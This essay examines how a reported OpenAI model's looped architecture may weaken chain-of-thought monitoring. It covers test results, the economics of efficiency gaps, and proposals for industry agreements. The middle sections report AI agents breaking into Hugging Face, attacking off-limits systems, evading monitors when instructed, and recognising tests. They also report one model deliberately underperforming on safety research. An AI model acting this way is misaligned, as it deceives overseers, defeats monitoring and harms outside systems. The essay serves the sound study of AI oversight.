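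Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, objected to relying on depth limits at all. Experts in circuit complexity had told him that a depth limit restricts a computation very little unless the limit is very low. Fabien Roger once proposed a high limit, suggesting that a model relies mainly on text if no hidden path is longer than 100,000 operations in sequence. GPT-3's forward pass has about 400 sequential operations, so a model could repeat it about 250 times and stay within that limit.

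How much depth is dangerous also depends on how much hidden reasoning a model would need to get around its overseers. The essay's author lowered an earlier estimate of this amount after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking exercises. The author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough for a robust plan but thinks 10 or 20 times might be.

Others objected on principle. Hashim reports that some people think no company should risk weakening monitoring to improve performance, because doing so breaks a norm that is easier to keep if nobody makes exceptions. On this view, it matters little whether Astra has two loops or four.

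### What the tests found

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using an expanded version of the company's 2025 monitorability tests. The score depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches and how often it clears innocent behaviour.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's result compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer reasoning |
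| Actions and final outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence that the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly so. In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. The gap remained in two other tests, where a change that the testers had made to the task influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change.

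Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to make it look innocent.

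This contrasts with an encouraging earlier result. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models, and none of the leading ones scored above 15.4% for control over their chains of thought. More reinforcement learning seemed to reduce that control, by more than a factor of ten in one small model, whereas Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.

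The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used competition mathematics problems to measure what Astra could do without writing any reasoning. It estimated a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high because similar problems may have been in its training data. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning, including some that require an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't write out the steps in its answer either.

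Astra still needs to reason in text to solve harder problems. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly while doing a programming job. A monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did detected this every time. This fits Pachocki's statement that the model is not much deeper than GPT-4. It also suggests that the danger is greatest for misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection on tasks of that kind, it sometimes succeeded.

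### Better behaviour

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it seemed better aligned, meaning more likely to do what its developers and users intend. The tests in this table ran without some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
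| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the chain of thought. Astra may have been flagged less often partly because its chain of thought reveals less. The first row doesn't have this problem, because it depends on whether the model carried out an attack.

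A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed this suspicion. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found high rates of suspicion in its own tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

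The UK institute found a weakness that OpenAI's hacking test had missed. The institute's simulated hacking exercises appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behavior in a real one is unclear.

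### The dispute over cause

OpenAI's researchers have blamed greater capability. Tomek Korbak, then at the company, said that monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent and not because of "architecture changes", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

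- **More supervised text.** Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
- **More self-control.** Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- **Better pretraining.** Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

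The system card makes the narrower claim that OpenAI is "quite confident" architectural changes do not account for the change in Astra's control over its chain of thought. This claim does not cover Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, which is also part of the problem and is what extra loops would most directly improve. OpenAI found that both abilities had increased together and was still investigating why control had increased.

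*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts most of OpenAI's main safety claims about Astra but doubts that recurrent depth has little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability. Pachocki's figure doesn't resolve this doubt, because it compares OpenAI's current models with GPT-4, not with each other. If GPT-5.6 Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

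According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, experiments with open models suggest that the time horizon without written reasoning doubles for every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, an 8.6-fold rise corresponds to roughly 2.3 times as many layers, a difference that Pachocki's statement allows. Greater depth could therefore explain the whole increase in theory, but it probably doesn't, because repeated layers should help less than new ones, the essay gives the 1.3 figure with limited confidence, and Astra's pretraining also improved. Still, the statement about GPT-4 doesn't rule out a substantial contribution from the loops.

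The monitorability section of the system card does not compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops. That comparison would be the most direct test, but training a second model of this size would be expensive. A pair of smaller models would be affordable but might miss an effect that appears only in large models.

### OpenAI's November study

The November study by Pachocki and a team at OpenAI gives architecture a larger role, counting some architectural changes among the causes of better reasoning without a chain of thought. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that the study followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and identified four factors, including architecture. The publication also reports that the wish to save compute contributed to the loss of transparency.

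This revises Pachocki's September list, which did not mention architecture. It is consistent with the system card, which ruled out architecture only as the cause of Astra's greater control. But it makes Korbak's simple contrast between intelligence and architecture hard to maintain. The study's summary mentions "some architectural changes" but does not specify whether they include Astra's loops, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall the loops caused.

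The contrast between capability and architecture may be misleading. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can reliably do more without written reasoning, and argues that architecture can add to the effect. An architecture that makes pretraining more efficient can therefore reduce monitorability in two ways. It may let the model do more steps between tokens, and it lowers perplexity for the same budget. OpenAI could count the second effect as greater capability, while a critic could just as reasonably attribute it to the architecture.

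Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Astra's control score therefore seems to be a warning sign, not a direct measure of how often monitoring will fail.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. The new model showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

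The card also includes a surprising result from the UK institute, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra for violations in a simulated security setting. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. A plausible explanation for an action can apparently persuade a monitor that nothing is wrong.

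That result conflicts with the usual assumption that more information helps a monitor, but the card does not give the number of cases or explain the difference. The two models come from the same family and may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. Other researchers have found cases in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not.

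Evidence can also be missing from the chain of thought. In a November report quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, and its chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to do worse.

### Efficiency and legibility

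If The Information's report is right, OpenAI adopted a more efficient design that could make its models' reasoning harder to follow. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to consider monitorability in such decisions. OpenAI released Astra knowing that monitorability had fallen, and two months later released a successor that was better at evading monitors in some tests.

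But OpenAI also seems to have held back. It reportedly limited the loops, and it has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". The limit on loops may have sacrificed little by comparison, since OpenAI would have stopped at a few loops anyway if more brought little benefit at this scale. We would need to know how much performance OpenAI gave up to tell whether the limit was a monitorability tax.

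Monitorability also fell largely because Astra needs to write less reasoning, which has little to do with the choice between rival designs. Users generally welcome a model that finishes sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises higher scores on a set of computer tasks in about 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol, though shorter reasoning may account for only part of that. A developer that rejected loops would still see written reasoning shrink as pretraining improved, unless it paid for longer reasoning than its customers needed.

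Astra is therefore weak evidence that competition forces developers to give up a readable design for a small saving. It is better evidence that ordinary improvements can make models less readable without any single decision to give up readability. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. But it has not said what the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

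## Whether a small efficiency gap decides the winner

OpenAI has not disclosed how much efficiency it gave up when it reportedly limited Astra's loops. We can still work out how much time a developer would lose, and how much more it would spend, for a gap of a given size. A 10% gap in compute sets a developer back roughly one to three weeks, which is less than some delays that developers have recently accepted for safety reasons.

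### The gap in days

Effective compute is the training compute a developer uses, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Suppose that it grows by a factor G each year, and that one developer's design needs g times as much compute as a rival's. To match the rival's current model, this developer has to wait until its own effective compute has grown by the factor g. After t years it has grown by G^t, so the wait is the t that solves G^t = g:

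t = ln g / ln G

If G is 10, a 10% gap causes a delay of 0.095/2.303 = 0.041 years, or about 15 days, and a twofold gap causes a delay of about 110 days. The 14-fold penalty that Sahoo and colleagues measured for diffusion pretraining would cause a delay of almost 14 months.

To estimate G, we multiply the growth rates of compute and software. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability, is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying by five gives a G of 50, with a range from 10 to 250.

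Other estimates differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is close to the top of that range, but it measures how fast developers reduce the compute needed for abilities that some model already has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings, improvements to the learning algorithm have added only about 30% a year since 2018. It suggests that some faster estimates may count the same gain twice, as better software and as better hardware. Growth of 30% a year would put G at about 6.5, without counting better data.

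| Yearly growth in effective compute (G) | Cost of a 10% gap | Cost of a twofold gap | Gap equivalent to a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 times | 19 days | 135 days | 7% |
| 10 times | 15 days | 110 days | 9% |
| 50 times | 9 days | 65 days | 16% |
| 250 times | 6 days | 46 days | 24% |

The last column uses the same formula in reverse to convert a delay of d years into an equivalent efficiency gap of G^d. When progress speeds up, a 10% gap is equivalent to a shorter delay, and each day of delay is equivalent to a larger gap. Faster progress therefore makes a slightly inefficient design easier to tolerate and a fixed period of safety testing before each release harder to tolerate.

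The smaller number of days is only partly reassuring, because a developer with a 10% gap is still 10% behind in effective compute on any date, whatever G is. A customer who compares the two models that day sees the same difference in ability as before.

### What faster progress does to the gap

Progress seems to have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A design with a loss 0.01 higher than a rival's would have been 166 days behind at the old rate, but would be 23 days behind at the new one.

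These slopes don't give us G directly. In the scaling formula, the yearly fall in loss is approximately

α·(L − E)·ln G

and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that nobody knows the irreducible loss E for this dataset. But if α and E have stayed the same, a fall seven times as fast means that ln G is at least seven times as large, because L − E has shrunk in the meantime. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing by half each year, for example, it would now be growing about 18-fold.

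A slow start of that kind is plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that period came mostly from reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models. The acceleration may also look sharper than it was. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but doubts this himself.

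Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A developer's lead or deficit in pretraining could therefore disappear later.

METR also estimates, using broader measures of ability, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

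This could make a small gap grow, because a developer with slightly weaker models also has slightly weaker automated researchers. Suppose that G is 50 and a 10% gap slows a developer's rate of progress by 1%. After a year the gap would be 14%. The strength of this effect at real companies is uncertain, but it is the main reason to worry about gaps that look harmless in the table.

### The gap in money

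Suppose that a developer charges $100 for a service that costs $50 to run, a margin of 50%. If a more readable design raises the running cost by 20%, the service costs $60 to run and the margin falls to 40%. In general, when running costs rise by a fraction x, a margin m falls to

m − x·(1 − m)

The same rise hurts a developer with thin margins much more. A service that costs $80 to run would now cost $96, so its margin would fall from 20% to 4%.

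A chip shortage makes the extra compute reduce profit further. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply in May 2026. If a developer already uses all its chips and needs 20% more compute per token, it can sell only about 83% as many tokens. In the first example, income would fall from $100 to $83 while costs stayed at $50. The margin would again be 40%, but total profit would fall by a third instead of a fifth, unless the developer used the shortage to raise its prices.

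Customers would notice nothing if the developer accepted the lower margin. To keep its $50 profit in the first example, it would have to raise the price by 10%. Businesses that pay by the token and can easily switch suppliers would probably react first, because they can run the same tasks on two models and compare the bills. Flat-fee subscribers might see only tighter usage limits. Almost everyone would notice slower answers, which are likely if the extra compute goes into longer written reasoning.

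Falling prices would soon make the difference hard to notice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the cost of running a model of given quality about threefold a year. At that pace, a customer who pays 10% extra is paying roughly what the cheaper service cost a month earlier. A large customer would still prefer the cheaper service if the two were otherwise the same.

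### Why small gaps might decide

A developer pays for an inefficient design in every training run, and the same percentage gap becomes harder for managers to ignore as runs get more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10% gap that adds $100 million to a $1 billion run would add about $1.2 billion to a run two years later.

Small gains also compound. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much and occasionally ten times as much. A company that turned down a single 1.2-fold gain for safety reasons would lose little. If it turned down five that multiplied together, it would need about 2.5 times as much compute to match a rival that accepted them all.

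Small efficiency gains can compound, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. A participant without ten average improvements would take about 1.5 times as long to train the model. In other settings the gains may overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined several transformer refinements, so multiplying the individual gains gives an upper estimate.

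Some gaps also grow with scale. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.050 and 0.052, increasing training compute fivefold each year would widen the gap by about 7% a year. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the LSTM and the transformer, the LSTM's disadvantage would almost double every year, and no developer could keep supplying the extra compute needed to offset it.

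One company may also be enough to start a switch. Suppose ten developers could each adopt a more efficient but less readable design, and each has a 5% chance of doing so within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one switches is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In practice they watch one another, so a first switch would make others more likely. An opinion article in Mint argues that Astra has already started such a race, because models that disclose less of their reasoning can be cheaper to run.

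A company that switches to a more efficient architecture forces its rivals to follow only if they can see that it has gained something. If the advantage is 10%, they might not be able to tell whether the company succeeded because of its architecture or because of better data.

### Differences that are usually larger

Better data has improved training efficiency more than better models and training methods have, at least at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained each model with up to 10^19 FLOPs and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. At that rate, better public data alone would make up for a 10% gap in about 12 weeks.

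Patel and Han's largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of a modern pretraining run, and they suspect that careful data selection helps small models most. They also warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. Many changes to the network and its training prevented failures that would have stopped developers from using more compute. An architecture can therefore matter a lot even if it looks only slightly more efficient in a small test.

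*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a different example, nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about 600 times less to train. It suggests that data could account for a factor of 8 in the saving, cheaper hardware for 6, learning algorithms for 5, and software tuned to the particular machines for 2.5. These are rough guesses that fit the total, but even the smallest is much larger than a 10% gap.

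Later training can also outweigh pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If so, the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

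Companies also differ in their overall progress and their supply of chips. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's sample of code, while OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. OpenAI would need about four and a half months at its recent pace to improve by the difference between the two. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

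Suppose that differences in data, chips, staff and luck favour neither of two developers, and leave them within a factor of two of each other about two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that the logarithm of the ratio between them follows a bell curve. If one developer then chooses an approach with a 10% efficiency disadvantage, it will be ahead 45% of the time instead of 50%. With a 1.4-fold disadvantage, that falls to 31%, and with a twofold disadvantage, to 16%. A 10% gap would therefore change the winner only in close contests, although it would always count against the same developer.

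Most other improvements are also available to a developer that keeps the less efficient design. In Patel and Han's experiments, the sum of the effects of newer data and newer models explained 88% of the variation in scores, so neither kind of improvement depended much on the other. A developer could therefore keep a readable design and still get almost the full benefit of better data. Its rivals would benefit too, so the gap would stay the same.

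### The hardware lottery

The more efficient design can also lose. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to text diffusion, which developers might neglect, even if it would be better in the long run, because the hardware favours transformers that generate one token at a time.

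Transformers have benefited from investment in chips, software and research. Current chips are very good at the large matrix multiplications that transformers need, and chips have probably become better suited to transformers since 2019. Engineers have written fast kernels, which are low-level programs that carry out an operation on a particular chip. One of these, FlashAttention, made some training runs about three times faster without changing what the network computes. Researchers have learned which learning rates, model shapes and data mixtures suit transformers, but they may have to guess for a rival design.

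*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that this kind of software work might speed up a rough first implementation about 20-fold, and that a further threefold gain might still be possible many months later. Suppose a new design needs 1.3 times less arithmetic than a transformer, but its kernels run at a third of the speed. It would take 2.3 times as long on the same chips. Most developers would give up on it, and nobody would write the faster kernels that could show its advantage.

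### Arthur's model of increasing returns

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how an early lead can become permanent. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even adopters who prefer the other choose the leading one, and its lead can only grow.

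Here is a simple example with invented numbers. Half of all developers mainly need exact recall, and value a transformer at 10 and a state-space model at 8. The other half mainly need to process long texts with little compute, and value the transformer at 6 and the state-space model at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of the design it chose by improving kernels and sharing what it has learned about tuning. Before these additions, the state-space model has the higher average value, 9 compared with 8, but three developers already use transformers.

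| Next developer's main need | Value of transformer | Value of state-space model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 9 | 10 | State-space model |
| Exact recall | 13 | 9 | Transformer |
| Exact recall | 14 | 9 | Transformer |
| Exact recall | 15 | 9 | Transformer |
| Long texts | 12 | 11 | Transformer |

The last developer would have preferred a state-space model if nobody had adopted either design. From this point on, every developer chooses the transformer.

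In this example, the transformer wins permanently once it leads by five adopters, and the state-space model once it leads by three. Each new developer is equally likely to be of either kind, so until then the transformer's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. The chance of reaching one threshold first is the distance from the other threshold divided by the distance between the two. From an equal start, the transformer wins 3 times in 8. With a head start of three adopters, it wins 6 times in 8, although it is the worse design on average.

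State-space layers have done better than this example suggests, because developers could combine them with attention. Hybrids keep some attention layers and reuse most of the transformer's chips, data and training methods. In Arthur's model, work on one technology does nothing for its rival, but in deep learning much of it carries over.

Lock-in should protect written reasoning fairly well against a design such as Coconut, which needs new training methods. It gives much less protection against recurrent depth, because that design reuses ordinary layers and kernels.

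Lock-in could also come to favour the less readable design. If most leading developers adopted recurrent depth, engineers would write software for it and chipmakers might adapt their products to it. A gap of a few per cent could then grow for a developer that had stayed with ordinary transformers, even though neither design had become better in principle.

### Safety costs that developers have accepted

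OpenAI has recently accepted compute overhead at least as large as a 10% efficiency gap in order to monitor its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

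The 20% overhead applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors. If that made up 30% of the company's compute, the overhead would be 6% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the estimate reflects internal research, so the overhead for serving customers may differ. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the cost directly to customers, and predicts that the company's margins will suffer instead.

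This spending also makes a readable design more valuable, because the investigators depend partly on the chain of thought. If a less readable architecture saved 10% of compute but made them much worse at their job, OpenAI would lose part of the benefit of the 20% it spends. A fair comparison has to subtract that loss from the saving.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. By the formula above, two weeks is equivalent to a gap of 9% if G is 10 and 16% if G is 50. These are probably upper limits, because other work continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

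Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The decision probably delayed OpenAI's next release by weeks rather than years, but the company had already paid to train GPT-6.1.

Anthropic has accepted longer delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". To improve security and alignment, Anthropic also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If G is 50, a six-week delay is equivalent to a 57% efficiency gap.

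The blog post's objections are that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. The post still argues that Anthropic did move something, because the company disclosed a delay in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but the delay certainly didn't make the share price collapse.

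These cases show that leading companies don't always take the fastest route. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up efficiency purely to benefit others, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had commercial and legal reasons to spend the money. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic wanted to prevent the theft of its model.

### Pauses and permanent costs

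A developer can recover from a pause more easily than the formula suggests, because new chips keep arriving and research continues while training is on hold. The developer may soon make up much of the lost progress. A less efficient design, however, wastes some of the capacity of every chip the developer buys from then on.

Pauses also have a clear cause and an end. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it was obvious why OpenAI needed to improve its security, and staff could list the work to finish before training resumed. The benefit of a readable architecture is harder to see because it is mostly problems that monitors catch early. Managers would have to defend the extra cost for each new model, perhaps years after the last serious incident, while engineers could calculate how much a switch would save.

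Monitoring is a continuing cost too, but OpenAI can concentrate it on the riskiest work and change the amount at any time. An ordinary architecture is much less flexible because a developer has to choose it before training. This makes it safer in one way, since a company under pressure can cut its monitoring in a day but usually has to train a new model to change its architecture. Recurrent depth may be more flexible if developers can increase the number of loops after training.

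Repeated pauses, however, can delay a developer more than a small permanent efficiency gap. Pausing for two weeks before each of six releases a year would take 12 weeks. If G is 50, a constant 10% gap would keep a developer about nine days behind, no matter how many models it trained. A developer that expected progress to speed up further might reasonably prefer the slightly less efficient design, if that design did reduce the need for pauses.

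The size of a developer's lead matters in either case. Anthropic could hold back Mythos for four months partly because it was ahead of its competitors. Even so, it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company a few weeks behind the leader could lose customers if it delayed that long, and it might find even a 10% efficiency gap hard to accept unless its rivals had to accept it too.

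## Rules and agreements that could keep the costlier option in use

A developer that would lose customers by keeping its models' reasoning readable might accept that loss if its rivals had to keep theirs readable too. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement saying that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Developers face the same pressure not to keep reasoning readable on their own. An agreement could relieve that pressure, depending on how much a developer would gain by leaving the agreement and how likely the others would be to notice.

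### A small payoff table

Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year while both keep readable reasoning (the numbers are invented). A developer that switches to a cheaper latent design takes business worth 3 from the other. The switch also makes a serious accident more likely, and that added risk costs each developer 2 in lost trust and tighter regulation. If both switch, neither takes business from the other, but the added risk costs each of them 4.

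| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 11 |
| **A switches** | A earns 11, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by switching, and B is in the same position. Both therefore switch and earn 6, although both would prefer to earn 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

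A developer gains by switching when the business it wins, g, is larger than its own share of the added risk, r. A small efficiency gap may not make g large enough. If the more efficient design won business worth only 1, a developer that switched alone would earn 9, less than if it had not switched, so both developers would keep readable reasoning without any agreement. Developers also use the chain of thought to find faults in their own models, which gives them another reason to keep it.

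The temptation to switch grows with the number of developers. Suppose one switch still does harm worth 4 in total, but ten developers share that harm equally. Each bears only 0.4, so even a small gain makes switching tempting. If all ten switch, each still ends up with 6.

An agreement can add a penalty F for switching. If the chance of being caught in a given year is q, switching stops paying when

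q·F > g − r

| Case | Gain from switching (g − r) | Chance of detection needed if the penalty is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, g = 1 | −1 | None |
| Two developers, g = 3 | 1 | 20% |
| Ten developers, g = 3 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Two developers, g = 8 | 6 | Even certain detection is not enough |

Rivals can also punish a switch by copying it. In the first table, a developer that switched secretly would earn 1 extra until its rival noticed and followed, then 4 less than before in every later year. That should deter a patient developer, but not one that expected the race to end within the year, so such agreements get weaker as AI progress speeds up.

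Estimates of the real gain vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a compute multiplier of 2 to 10. The small experiments described earlier gave more mixed results. Delaney's team informally asked people working on technical AI safety how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time artificial general intelligence arrives. The median answer was tenfold, but answers varied hugely.

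Delaney and colleagues argue that the size of the monitorability tax relative to the benefit to society determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or developers need domestic or international rules. The benefit to society matters because r counts only the harm to developers. If most of the harm from an accident fell on other people, developers might all be content to switch, and only a government would have reason to stop them.

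### Proposals before and after Astra

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to settle on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that released a model with an unreadable architecture would explain the decision in its system card. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to these measures.

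In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended similar ideas as industry norms. One is that developers should, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers. This advice covers only designs that are otherwise equal, and developers in the payoff table switch because the designs are not. The Forum's brief also suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable, though it allows other considerations to override its advice.

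Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The written norm was much weaker, and it is hard to call a few loops a clear breach of it.

The episode led to calls for firmer rules. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote that everyone should want "shared bounds for monitorability", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo wanted "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will, but neither he nor Carroll proposed a numerical limit.

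A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose:

- **Depth.** Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification.
- **Evidence.** They would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.
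- **Policy.** They would state which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Stopping work on a prototype costs a company much less than abandoning a finished product.

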